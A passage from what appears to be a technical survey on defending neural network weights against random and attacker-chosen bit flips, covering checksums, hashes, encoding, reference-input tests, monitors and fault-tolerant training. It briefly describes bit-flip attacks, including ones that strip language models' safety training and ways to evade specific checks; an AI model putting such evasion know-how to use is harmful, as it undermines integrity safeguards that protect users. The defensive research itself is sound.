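A small embedded device may have neither error-correcting memory nor hardware tags, and a customer who rents a GPU can't change its memory controller. In these cases, the software that runs the network, or the accelerator, can check the weights. A message authentication code (MAC) over every layer would detect almost any change to them, but most designers have looked for faster checks that exploit how networks compute or how attackers choose which bits to flip.

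### Checking a matrix product

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying a matrix of inputs, A, by a matrix of weights, B. Multiplying the column sums of A by B must give the column sums of the product, C = AB. According to *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced checks of this kind in 1984. Their method, algorithm-based fault tolerance, detects errors in the arithmetic circuits, which error-correcting memory does not.

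In this example, a semicolon separates the rows of each matrix:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The column sums of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying them by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which are also the column sums of C. If a fault turns the 19 into 27, the first column adds up to 70 and the check fails. Row sums work the same way: the row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 41 and 93, the row sums of C. With the fault, the first row adds up to 49 instead of 41. The wrong value is where the failing row and column meet, and subtracting the excess of 8 corrects it.

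The column check misses a weight that was already wrong before the multiplication. Suppose a bit flip in memory changes the weight 5 to 7. The product is then [21 22; 49 50], with column sums of 70 and 72. Multiplying the summed inputs, 4 and 6, by the damaged B also gives 70 and 72, so the check passes. The version that Huang and colleagues describe for language models has this gap, because it multiplies the summed inputs by whatever weights are in memory. Storing the row sums of B, computed while the weights are intact, fixes this. Multiplying the inputs by the stored sums still gives 41 and 93, but the rows of the product now add up to 43 and 99, so the check detects the error.

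Errors can also cancel. If C becomes [27 14; 35 58], all four entries are wrong but every row and column sum is correct. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) notes that infinitely many such patterns exist even for a 2 × 2 matrix. An n × n matrix has n² entries but only 2n − 1 independent row and column sums, which leaves (n − 1)² independent ways for errors to cancel. As with MILR's check, only an attacker is likely to make errors cancel.

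Rounding also makes floating-point sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the software has to tolerate small differences and misses errors smaller than the tolerance. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) reports that when a GPU stores its results in bfloat16, rounding hides the errors the checksum is meant to detect. Checksums also require extra memory accesses, and memory access already limits the speed of language models. Huang and colleagues therefore protect only selected layers, and they report that this prevents most of the accuracy loss with a fraction of the overhead of full protection.

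### What a secret adds

An attacker can easily make errors cancel in a plain sum because it is known to multiply each entry by 1. Freivalds' algorithm instead has the checker pick a secret random vector s and compare A(Bs) with Cs. In the example with four wrong entries, the errors are [8 −8; −8 8], so the two sides differ by 8(s₁ − s₂) in the first row and by the negative of that in the second. This difference is zero for a plain sum, where s₁ = s₂ = 1, but with random multipliers it is zero only if s₁ and s₂ happen to be equal.

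*Maverick* (2026), which applies the algorithm to language models, states that any wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1/q if the arithmetic is modulo a prime q. For a prime near 2²⁴, this bound is about one in 17 million. An attacker who does not know s cannot improve these odds.

*Slalom* (2018) used this check for networks that run on an untrusted processor. A small trusted part of the computer calculates Bs once, since the weights are fixed, and keeps s secret. Each check then takes one multiplication per input value and one per output value, so a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 8,192 multiplications instead of the 16.8 million needed to recompute it. Because Bs is calculated from the clean weights, the check also detects later changes to the weights. Reusing s for n checks makes a missed error at most n times as likely. The method detects random errors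 and errors chosen by an attacker equally well, but does not repair them.

### RADAR and HASHTAG

The first checks designed against bit-flip attacks on stored weights were simpler and missed more changes. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) is based on the observation that the standard attack on 8-bit networks nearly always flips a weight's top bit, which changes the weight by 128. RADAR adds up the weights in a group and stores the two bits of the sum worth 128 and 256. One top-bit flip changes the 128 bit, and two flips in the same direction change the 256 bit.

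Two flips of the same bit position in opposite directions cancel in a sum of the weights. For example, the 8-bit weights 20 and −30 add up to −10. Flipping their top bits gives −108 and 98, which also add up to −10.

RADAR makes such pairs hard to find by building each group from weights that are a secret distance apart. With 128 weights and a distance of eight, one group contains weights 0, 8, 16 and so on, and the next contains 1, 9, 17 and so on. If the 20 and the −30 are neighbours, they belong to different groups, so each group's sum changes by 128 and both groups fail the check. Two weights that an attacker picks at random share a group with probability 15/127, or about 12%.

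A second secret, a 16-bit key, determines which weights RADAR adds and which it subtracts. If the two weights do share a group, half of the time one is added and the other subtracted, so the changes add up to 256 instead of cancelling. With the key, the pair goes undetected only about 6% of the time. However, two flips in the same direction, which a plain sum always detects, cancel half of the time under the random signs if they share a group.

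In tests on ResNet-18, ten chosen bit flips cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%, and RADAR detected 9.6 of the ten on average. RADAR then sets every weight in a failing group to zero, which works fairly well because most weights are already close to zero. Zeroing the weights raised accuracy to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and 66.3% with groups of 128. For groups of 512, the stored bits took up 5.6 KB, and checking added under 2% to the running time in simulation.

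Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the checksum but not the secrets. This attacker added ten flips to cancel the effect of the first ten on the checksum, but interleaving kept the detection rate about the same. An attacker can also avoid flipping the top bit, but on the smaller ResNet-20 this attack needed about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage. Storing a third bit of each sum allows these flips to be detected too.

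RADAR is less suited to natural faults. It detects a flip that changes a weight by v with a probability of about v/128, which averages one in four over the eight bit positions. Most of the missed flips are harmless, but when RADAR detects a harmless flip, it zeroes up to 512 good weights.

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) replaced the sum with an 8-bit hash. The software goes through a layer's weights in a secret order, XORs each with the running hash and looks up the result in a table that contains every number from 0 to 255 once, in random order. Different inputs to the table always give different outputs, so a single changed weight always changes the final hash. If several weights change, the later changes can cancel the earlier ones, with a probability of 1/256.

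HASHTAG saves time by hashing only the layers that an attack is most likely to hit. Hashing one to five layers was enough to detect all 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers, with no false alarms and at most 1.3 KB of storage. However, these attacks did not try to avoid the hashed layers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume an attacker who knows which layers are hashed, and such an attacker could look for harmful bits in the others. In MobileNetV2, 48 of the 53 layers had no hash. HASHTAG also misses any natural fault outside the hashed layers. Hashing every layer would cover both cases but take more time. HASHTAG can repair the weights only by reloading them.

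### DeepNcode

*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) changes how memory represents the weights instead of adding a check on them. It stores each 4-bit or 8-bit weight as a longer word from a Hamming code. One or two bit flips never turn one valid word into another, so the method detects every natural single or double flip within a weight. Three random flips in a 7-bit word produce another valid word in seven of 35 cases, or 20%.

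DeepNcode assigns codewords to weight values in a way designed to resist attackers. In ordinary 4-bit storage, −1 is 1111 and 7 is 0111, so flipping the top bit turns one into the other. DeepNcode gives such pairs the codewords that are furthest apart, so the same change takes seven flips.

| Weight | Stored length | Extra memory | Fewest flips between valid words | Average increase in flips needed by existing attacks |
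|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 7 bits | 75% | 3 | 6.6 times |
| 4 bits | 8 bits | 100% | 4 | 7.5 times |
| 4 bits | 9 bits | 125% | 4 | 7.6 times |
| 8 bits | 12 bits | 50% | 3 | 11.3 times |
| 8 bits | 13 bits | 62.5% | 4 | 11.4 times |
| 8 bits | 14 bits | 75% | 4 | 12.4 times |

The last column overstates the protection against an attacker who knows the code. Velčický and colleagues attacked unprotected networks, then counted how many flips the same weight changes would take with the code. An informed attacker would choose changes that take fewer flips. With the 7-bit code, turning −1 into 7 takes seven flips, but turning it into 6 takes only three and does nearly as much damage. The guaranteed minimum is therefore three or four flips per changed weight. These are still hard to produce, because they must hit particular bits of one short word, and even GPUThor rarely produced two flips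 in the same 16 bytes.

Velčický and colleagues argue that DeepNcode could detect 100% of attacks, but they did not measure a detection rate. They reason that a half-finished change leaves an invalid word, which software that decodes the weights every few seconds would detect before the attacker finished. Assuming that Rowhammer flips 0.31 bits per second, they conclude that the easiest attack on a protected 4-bit ResNet-20 would take 11 seconds. They seem to have multiplied the number of flips by the rate instead of dividing by it. The attack needs about 36 flips, which would take nearly two minutes, so their case is stronger than they state.

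Decoding before every inference would add about 37% to the running time of this network. Decoding once per thousand inferences makes the added time negligible, but between decodings the network runs on decoded weights that the code does not protect. For ResNet-20, that interval lasts less than a second. DeepNcode does not repair corrupted weights, so the system has to reload them.

*SANAI* (2026) embeds the check bits of an error-correcting code in the weights and uses a secret key to spread neighbouring weights across different code words, so that an attacker cannot easily concentrate flips in one word. A protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored 83.8% on a set of school science questions after 6% of its bits had flipped at random. At an error rate of 1%, unprotected models did no better than guessing. *SANAI* also repaired most of the damage from flips chosen by an attacker, although a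 few targeted attacks still succeeded.

### LM-Fix and a fixed test input

A system can also check the network's behavior instead of its weights. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) ran a much smaller network alongside the main one and repeated the computation whenever the two disagreed. This reduced the risk from faults by up to 90% and added about 10% more computation. Repetition helps only if the fault has disappeared by the second run, so it does not correct a flipped weight, which stays in memory.

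Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks*, tested two other detectors on image classifiers. One regularly runs a reference input and compares the result with a stored copy of the correct output. The other raises an alarm when the share of active neurons in a layer leaves its normal range. Both typically detected more than 96% of faults.

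Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, applied the reference-input method to language models. After answering a prompt, the model processes a fixed test text and generates one token. The software compares the values from which the model would choose that token with a stored copy, and it releases the answer only if they match exactly. The researchers flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times in each of ten models. These are the results for five of them:

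| Model and number format | Detected, 1-token test | Detected, 200-token test | Detected, 1,000-token test | Extra time, 200 tokens | Extra time, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, float32 | 47.6% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 7.7% | 28.9% |
| Phi-4 mini, 8-bit integer | 34.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bfloat16 | 18.9% | 93.6% | 98.1% | 4.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, float16 | 24.3% | 91.1% | 97.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
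| QwQ 30B, 8-bit float | 9.6% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 2.8% | 9.2% |

Longer tests detect more bit flips because each additional token adds another chance that a small error will not be rounded away. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits and did not meaningfully affect how well the models predicted text. With several flips at once, the detection rate approached 100%.

LM-Fix repairs the damage by finding the faulty layer, then locating the wrong weights and solving for their correct values, much as MILR does. It treats each weight's bits as an integer, which avoids MILR's rounding errors. The data it stores takes up 1.9–5% of the model's memory and lets it restore up to 50 wrong weights per layer. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that this repair is over 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

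The LM-Fix paper also tests two published attacks that remove a model's safety training with 5 to 25 bit flips. LM-Fix detected and repaired all of the flips on Llama 3.2 3B, but neither attack was designed to evade it. An attacker who knew the test text could look for flips that leave its output unchanged. For example, some models store a separate table of input vectors with one row per token. The test reads only the rows for tokens in its text, so it would miss a flip in any other row. Keeping the text secret and changing it often would make this kind of evasion harder.

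The test also misses a brief fault in the arithmetic circuits that corrupts the answer but ends before the test runs. An exact comparison requires the hardware to round the same way every time, or undamaged models will fail the test.

### BARE-AI and built-in performance monitors

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) monitors the network while it processes real inputs, so no separate test is needed. Counters inside the accelerator record statistics on each layer's output, such as the share of values near zero and how often extreme values occur. A small classifier on the same chip, trained on examples of clean and attacked networks, classifies the pattern as normal or abnormal. The counters and the classifier need only a few kilobytes of on-chip memory, which Rowhammer cannot reach.

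Detection depends on which bit flips. For 32-bit weights, the detection rate was 95–98% for exponent bits, 90–93% for the sign bit and 70–75% for mantissa bits. With one random bit flip in an image classifier, BARE-AI detected the flip in 91.3% of trials, with a false alarm rate of 4.2%. If that rate applied to every inference, a camera system that classified 30 images per second would raise more than one false alarm per second. A checksum or hash over integer weights raises no false alarms on intact weights, because they always give the same result.

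The monitors add under 3% to the accelerator's energy use, under 4% to its area and about 10% to its running time. Using only 20 counters reduces the added running time to 6.3% and still gives 93.6% detection. These overheads come from a simulated chip design, while the detection rates come from software on a GPU. The software used a larger combination of classifiers than the tiny neural network planned for the chip, and Rahaman and colleagues do not report separate detection rates for the tiny network.

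Unlike LM-Fix, BARE-AI has been tested against an attacker who knows the defence. Rahaman and colleagues simulated attacks that chose bits and inputs together to disturb the monitored statistics as little as possible. The detection rate was still 94.3% on ResNet-18 and 93.8% on ViT-B, a transformer image classifier. They did not report this test for language models, on which BARE-AI already missed ordinary attacks more often.

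BARE-AI repairs a suspicious layer by resetting every weight that lies unusually far from the layer's average to that average.

| Model | Flips | Accuracy before attack | After attack | After repair | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 97.8% |
| ViT-B | 20 | 85.0% | 25.0% | 81.0% | 93.0% |
| BERT-Large | 200 | 91.0% | 1.25% | 9% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% | 82% |
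| Qwen3-0.6B | 100 | 67.8% | 15.0% | 28.0% | 84% |

Rahaman and colleagues attribute the poor results on language models to errors that accumulate over many layers and to the loss of a weight's exact value when an average replaces it. A language model that triggers the alarm would therefore still need a clean copy of its weights. The method also repairs sign flips poorly. When the average is near zero, a large weight is about as far from it after its sign flips as before, so the repair cannot distinguish damaged weights from large healthy ones. After 100 sign flips, the repair raised ResNet-18's accuracy on small colour photographs only from 29.3% to 46.9%, compared with 93.1% before the attack. Another table in the paper gives 94.1% after repair for what appears to be the same attack, which is higher than the undamaged network's accuracy.

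## Training one network to tolerate both random and chosen bit flips

Checks on the weights find damage only after it has happened, and the system must then repair it. A designer can also train the network so that flipped bits change few of its answers. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) tried to make one network tolerate both the random flips caused by saving energy and those an attacker chooses.

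### Saving energy by accepting errors

A neural-network accelerator keeps weights in on-chip memory, and the memory's energy use falls with the square of the supply voltage. Below a certain voltage some memory cells fail, and the bit error rate rises exponentially as voltage drops further. On the memory chips Stutz and colleagues used as their reference, tolerating a 1% bit error rate would cut memory energy by about 30%. SECDED cannot handle that rate, because 13.5% of 64-bit words would contain two or more wrong bits.

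Each chip has its own pattern of weak cells. Earlier methods measured the pattern and trained the network to tolerate it. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern with 2.5% of bits flipped, it misclassified 7.4% of test images under that pattern but 61.6% under random patterns at the same rate. A manufacturer using this approach would have to measure and train separately for every chip and voltage. Stutz and colleagues therefore looked for a network that tolerates any random pattern.

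Their main test network has 5.5 million weights and sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, so random guessing gives 90% error.

### Robust quantization

With 8-bit weights, the quantization step is q/127, where q is the largest magnitude the format must cover. Flipping the top bit changes a weight by 128 steps, or about q. If the whole network shares one q, a flip in a layer of small weights can cause an error about as large as the largest weight in the network. At a bit error rate of 0.05%, the test error was 86.0% with one q for the whole network and 5.5% with a separate q for each layer. Without flips, both had a test error below 5%.

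Smaller details of how weights are converted to integers also affected the error. Fitting the range to each layer's actual minimum and maximum increased the error at first, because the top bit of a signed integer no longer matched the sign of the weight. Switching to unsigned integers fixed this. Rounding to the nearest integer, instead of dropping the fraction as common software does, reduced the error further. Together these changes reduced the error at a 0.5% bit error rate from 24.8% to 11.3%. With 4-bit weights, rounding alone reduced the error at a 0.05% bit error rate from 90.4% to 5.8%. Tests on undamaged networks alone would hardly show any of these effects.

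### Why clipping the weights helps

Weight clipping keeps every weight between −c and c throughout training. Making the weights smaller does not make the network more tolerant of bit flips, because the errors shrink in proportion to the weights, and scaling all the weights down usually leaves the network's decisions unchanged.

The benefit comes from combining the limit on weight size with the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Training pushes that probability towards 1, which requires a large gap between the correct class's score and the other scores. If no single weight can be large, many weights have to contribute to the gap.

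Suppose a class needs a score of 2 and every input to the last layer is 1. Without a limit on weight size, one weight of 2 is enough. Its 8-bit code is 127, or 01111111, and flipping the top bit changes the code to −1, so the score falls from 2 to about zero. With a limit of 0.1, the score needs at least 20 weights, and the same flip in one of them lowers it only to about 1.9. Twenty weights have 20 times as many bits that can flip, but independent errors partly average out. At the same bit error rate, the random variation in the score is smaller by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

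Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training the network to be less confident. With a weight limit of 0.15, a bit error rate of 1% produced 13.1% test error. When they set the training target for the correct class to 0.9 instead of 1, the error rose to 29.4%, almost as high as the 32.1% without clipping. A limit of 0.025 was too tight for the network to reach high confidence, and its error without bit flips rose from 4.3% to 7.1%. Setting a separate limit for each layer worked better than using one limit for all, since some layers naturally have much larger weights.

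### Training with random bit errors

Random bit error training adds simulated faults. It looks for the weights w that minimize

E[ L(f(x; w̃), y) + L(f(x; w), y) ]

where f(x; w) is the network's output for image x, y is the correct label, L is the cross-entropy loss and E is the average over the training images and the random faults. To obtain w̃, the software quantizes w, flips each bit with probability p and converts the result back to ordinary numbers. The first term penalizes mistakes made with damaged weights, and the second preserves accuracy with intact ones. Every step uses new random flips but updates the undamaged weights. The flips begin only once the network has learned something, because flips from the start can prevent it from learning at all.

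The table gives the test error on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights. Each row adds one ingredient to the row above.

| Training | No flips | 0.5% of bits flipped | 1% flipped | 1.5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantization | 4.3% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 68.7% |
| With clipping per layer | 5.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| With random bit errors (p = 1%) | 4.6% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 7.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from clipping. At a bit flip rate of 1%, clipping lowers error by 25 percentage points, and adding random bit flips during training lowers it by less than one more point. Training with flips helps more at higher flip rates and with fewer bits per weight. A network trained this way also kept its error below 8% under fault patterns measured on two real chips, even though the faults on one chip were concentrated in columns.

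For 8-bit weights, accepting an increase in test error of less than 0.8 percentage points saves about 20% of the energy. For 4-bit weights, accepting an increase of less than two points saves about 30%. These savings depend on errors occurring only in the weights, but on-chip memory also holds the input image and the intermediate values, called activations. Flipping 0.5% of the bits in the activations raised the error of the network in the last row to 19.8%. Training with faults in weights, inputs and activations together helped, but it doubled the fault-free error to 9.2%.

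### Training with chosen bit errors

For deliberate faults, Stutz and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the weights and can flip up to ε bits, but no more than one in each weight. Adversarial bit error training minimizes

E[ max L(f(x; w̃), y) ]

where the maximum covers all damaged versions w̃ that this attacker could produce. Adversarial training against manipulated images has the same form, with the change in the input instead of the weights. The software cannot find the true maximum among so many combinations, so at each step it runs a short search for harmful flips and trains on the result.

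All the networks in the next table use robust quantization, and all but the first limit every weight to 0.05. Each entry is the worst test error over 80 attack runs.

| Training | 160 chosen flips | 320 | 480 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantization only | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Clipping | 20.5% | 60.8% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Clipping and random errors (p = 2%) | 14.7% | 33.9% | 54.2% | 80.4% |
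| Clipping and chosen errors (ε = 160) | 15.2% | 26.2% | 55.1% | 77.4% |

Training with random errors gives almost as much protection as training with chosen ones, and slightly more at 160 and 480 flips. This is surprising because training on images with random noise generally does not protect a network from adversarial examples. Scale probably explains the difference, since a 2% bit error rate flips about 880,000 bits at every training step, 110,000 of them top bits, while the attacker can flip at most 640.

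The result does not hold in every case. On handwritten digits, 240 chosen flips caused 81.2% error after training with random errors and 41.7% after training with chosen ones. Training against attacks aimed at a particular wrong answer reduced the error further, to 31.2%. On the harder TinyImageNet photographs, training with chosen errors was also better at 160 flips, with 61.1% error compared with 76.7% for random errors, but no version withstood 240 flips.

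### Limiting activations

Range limits take less work because they need no retraining. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents a version called Ranger. Ranger records the largest activation in each layer on a sample of the training data and then cuts any larger value down to that bound. It applies the same bound to operations that cannot increase a value when they run correctly, such as picking the maximum of several activations, because a fault there could otherwise pass unchecked into the next layer.

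In tests on six image classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of injected faults that changed the answer from 14.9% to 0.4%, with about 0.5% more computation and no loss of accuracy. In one driving network, a fault changed the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger restored it to 156.91°. Chen and colleagues injected faults only into calculations because they assumed ECC protects the memory. They left out the last layer, where limiting values does not help, and did not consider an attacker.

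*FT-ClipAct* (Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, 2019) tested random flips in the weights and set activations above the threshold to zero instead of to the bound. Hoang and colleagues chose each threshold by testing candidates under simulated faults. With one bit in two million flipped, AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.4% with this method and 51.2% without it, compared with 72.8% for the undamaged network. Zeroing is riskier for correct values that exceed the threshold. When Chen and colleagues tried it on VGG16, the network misclassified three of five images.

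A small example shows which flips a bound can neutralize. Suppose that a network chooses class A if

0.5 × h₂ − 0.1 × h₁

is positive and class B otherwise. The activations h₁ and h₂ each come from one weight of 0.5, with inputs of 1 and 8, so h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 4. The layer's bound is 10, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

| Fault | h₁ | h₂ | Result without the bound | Result with the bound |
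|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 4 | 1.95, class A | 1.95, class A |
| Top exponent bit of the first weight | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 4 | About −10³⁷, class B | 1, class A |
| Sign bit of the second weight | 0.5 | 0 | −0.05, class B | −0.05, class B |

The bound on activations reduces the out-of-range value, leaving a tolerable error. The sign flip changes a weight from 0.5 to −0.5. The resulting activation is zero, which is within the normal range, so the bound has no effect.

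Sign flips can do great damage if an attacker chooses them well. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, found that even 100,000 random sign flips had little effect on many image classifiers, while two chosen ones reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8%. *FitAct* (2021) criticizes using one activation bound for a whole layer, because no single value suits all its neurons, and proposes finer-grained bounds. These would catch more abnormal values, but an activation wrongly set to zero would still fall within them.

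### Flattening the loss around the trained weights

Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, start from the shape of the loss. At the end of training, a small change δ in the weights increases the loss by about

½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the changes to the individual weights are random and independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the average increase is ½σ² times the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. A smaller trace means a flatter loss and a network that is less sensitive to such changes. Hessian-aware training therefore minimizes

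L + α × trace(H)

where α sets the weight of the second term. The software estimates the trace from random vectors, since the full matrix would have trillions of entries even for a small network.

The formula holds only for small changes, and a flipped exponent bit can change a weight by 10³⁸. In a small digit classifier, 48.3% of the weights had at least one bit that, if flipped, could cut accuracy by more than a tenth. Hessian-aware training reduced that share to 38.8%, while other methods that flatten the loss reduced it by about one percentage point at most. In DeiT-Tiny, a transformer that classifies images, Hessian-aware training reduced the share from 43.7% to 36.8%.

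Pranto and colleagues also tested chosen flips with the bit-flip attack of Rakin and colleagues. Reducing accuracy to the level of guessing took 31 flips instead of 13 on ResNet-18, and 29 instead of 11 on ResNet-50. Unlike Stutz and colleagues, they did not test many random flips at once over a range of bit error rates. They also did not test an attack designed against their method. Their method made training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 take about ten times as long. Flattening only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-50 reduced the extra time to about 19%.

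More than a third of DeiT-Tiny's weights remain vulnerable to a single flip, and a well-informed attacker needs only one of them. Having fewer vulnerable weights therefore mainly helps against random faults and poorly aimed attacks.

### Rotating the activations of a language model

Retraining a large language model is expensive. *Rotated Robustness* avoids it by changing how the model represents its activations. In language models, a few activation channels are often far larger than the rest. An error ΔW in a weight changes the output by x × ΔW, where x is the activation that the weight multiplies, so errors in weights attached to these channels do the most damage. The defence spreads the large values over many channels with a matrix Q that satisfies QQᵀ = I:

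XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Here X contains the activations and W the weights. The software computes QᵀW once in advance and applies Q to the activations while the model runs. The product still equals XW, apart from rounding.

For two channels, Q can replace the activations a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Activations of 6 and 0.2 then become about 4.38 and 4.10. Weights of 0.1 and 0.3 become about 0.28 and −0.14, so the output is still 0.66. An error of 0.5 in the first weight now changes the output by 2.2 instead of 3. Spreading a large activation over more channels reduces the effect much further. In the Llama-2-7B layer that contains one known fatal bit, the largest activation reaches 9.44. Spreading it over all 4,096 channels adds only 9.44/√4,096, or about 0.15, to each.

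The tests covered both kinds of flips in 8-bit weights. For random flips, the researchers ran 1,000 trials on each of four models at a bit error rate of 3 in 10,000. They counted a trial as a failure if perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, exceeded 100. Without protection, Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4% of trials and the other three models in 0.1–0.2%. With rotation, no trials failed. With RADAR, every trial failed because at this error rate it zeroes far too many healthy weights.

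Chosen flips pushed all eight unprotected models past the same threshold within 18 flips. With Rotated Robustness, OPT-125M crossed it at the 79th flip and Qwen2.5-0.5B at the 99th, while the other six were still below it after 100. Most of this benefit comes from rotation in general. QuaRot, a rotation method meant only to improve quantization, did equally well on the five larger models, though Rotated Robustness did better on the three smallest. Rotated Robustness slows prompt processing by 5–14% and token generation by 0.5–10%.

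The researchers also considered an attacker who knows the rotation. They took three single-bit flips that each wreck an unprotected model and calculated how many flips would reproduce the same damage in the rotated weights. It would take between 1,906 and 12,197, compared with two for RADAR. They acknowledge that this is not a lower bound, because an attacker could look for different damage that takes fewer flips. The tests also exclude the model's word embeddings, its normalization weights and the scale factors that convert integers back to weights. An error in one scale factor alters a whole group of weights.

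### More flips, but no guaranteed minimum

All these defences raise the number of flips that known attacks need, but none comes with a proof that fewer flips cannot succeed. The measured protection also depends heavily on the attack. Stutz and colleagues tested their adversarially trained network against two attacks, each with 640 flips. The method of Rakin and colleagues raised the network's error to only 25.9%, while the stronger attack developed by Stutz and colleagues raised it to 77.4%.

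An earlier defence that restricted weights to two values fared worse. Its developers reported that an attack needed 541 flips to break it, but a later attack needed only 35. *BitHydra* (2025) describes an attack that makes language models produce extremely long answers. Clipping each layer's weights to their original range while the model ran did not stop this attack on Qwen1.5 or Llama-3. Clipping at that stage removes extreme values but, unlike clipping during training, does not make the model spread its reliance over more weights.

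A MAC does offer a minimum level of protection, since any change to the data will almost certainly fail the check. But it cannot protect memory that a designer deliberately runs at a voltage where bits flip. At a bit error rate of 1%, over 99% of 64-byte lines contain at least one wrong bit, so nearly every check would fail. An accelerator could instead check the tags while it copies the weights from external memory, where Rowhammer is a threat, and rely on the network's tolerance once the weights are in low-voltage memory on the chip. An attacker who can lower the chip's voltage further could still cause errors after the check, and the network would then be safe only up to the error rates it was trained to tolerate.

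## Adversarial training that makes a network less tolerant of faults

Stutz and colleagues damaged a network's weights during training so that it would learn to tolerate flipped bits. Adversarial training, the standard defence against manipulated inputs, changes the training images instead. It teaches a network to resist small changes to its inputs, but in most experiments so far, the resulting network has resisted changes to its weights less well than an ordinary network.

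### What adversarial training minimizes

Adversarial training looks for the weights w that minimize

E[ max L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

where δ is the change to the image x, and y, L and E again stand for the correct label, the loss and the average over the training images. The maximum covers every change δ that alters no pixel by more than a limit ε, often 8/255 of the brightness range. As with chosen bit flips, the software approximates the maximum with a short search at each training step.

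The weights in this formula are always intact, so nothing in it limits the effect of a damaged weight. Suppose one network computes a score from a single hidden neuron with a weight of 1, and another uses ten identical copies of that neuron, each with a weight of 0.1. The two networks give the same score for every possible image, so their adversarial loss is the same. But if one of these weights gets stuck at zero, the first network loses the whole score and the second loses a tenth of it.

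These two networks also have the same ordinary training loss. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect adversarially trained networks to tolerate faults better than ordinary ones. Only experiments can show whether they tolerate faults worse.

### Small changes to every weight

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained small networks with four dense layers to recognise MNIST handwritten digits. They then attacked the images and the weights together, changing every pixel and every weight in 100 small steps. Each step moved the values in the direction that raised the loss, with separate limits on the total change to pixels and to weights.

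The adversarially trained network resisted changes to the images but was less accurate than the ordinary network when the weights changed. Training against weight changes made the network only slightly better than the ordinary one at resisting changes to the images.

To protect against both, Tsai and colleagues calculated how far such changes can shift the margin, the correct class's score minus another class's score. The network prefers the wrong class only if the margin falls below zero. Suppose that every weight in one layer may change by up to 0.01 and that the layer's inputs are 1 and 2. The limit then follows layer by layer:

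- Each output of the changed layer shifts by at most 0.01 × (1 + 2) = 0.03. ReLU cannot make this error larger.
- A neuron in the next layer with weights of 0.5 and −1 shifts by at most 0.03 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.045. If no other neuron in that layer has a larger sum of absolute weights, 0.045 is the limit for the whole layer.
- In the last layer, suppose that the weights for the two classes differ by 2 for one input and 0.5 for the other. The margin then shifts by at most 0.045 × (2 + 0.5) = 0.1125.

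If the margin was 0.2, no such change to the weights can make the network prefer the other class. The full version of this calculation allows changes to the image and to all layers at once. It gives two limits, which the researchers added to the training loss:

L + ατ + βζ

Here ζ bounds the effect of weight changes alone, and τ bounds the additional effect of changing the image while the weights also change. The software calculates each bound for whichever wrong class makes it largest, and α and β determine how strongly training reduces these bounds. Training therefore favours networks in which errors grow little from layer to layer.

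Combining adversarial training with the ζ term gave the best results. Tsai and colleagues scored each network by the area under the curve for its accuracy over the whole range of image and weight changes. The best combined network scored about 24% higher than the one with adversarial training alone. The combination also did better than using both terms without adversarial examples.

Some of the improvement may have come from milder adversarial training, since the two combined networks trained with pixel limits of 0.08 and 0.03, while the network with adversarial training alone used 0.09. The calculation also assumes the worst case at every layer, so the limits it produces grow quickly with depth. The same group acknowledges in a companion paper, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), that this restricts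 the method to small weight changes. A flipped exponent bit changes a weight by far more than the method can handle.

A more direct approach would be to extend the maximum in the training formula to include weight changes. Tsai and colleagues considered this meaningless because training would then maximize and minimize over the same weights, and they report in a companion paper that a simple version was ineffective. But Stutz and colleagues used this form of training against chosen bit flips, and it helped.

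### Weights stuck at zero

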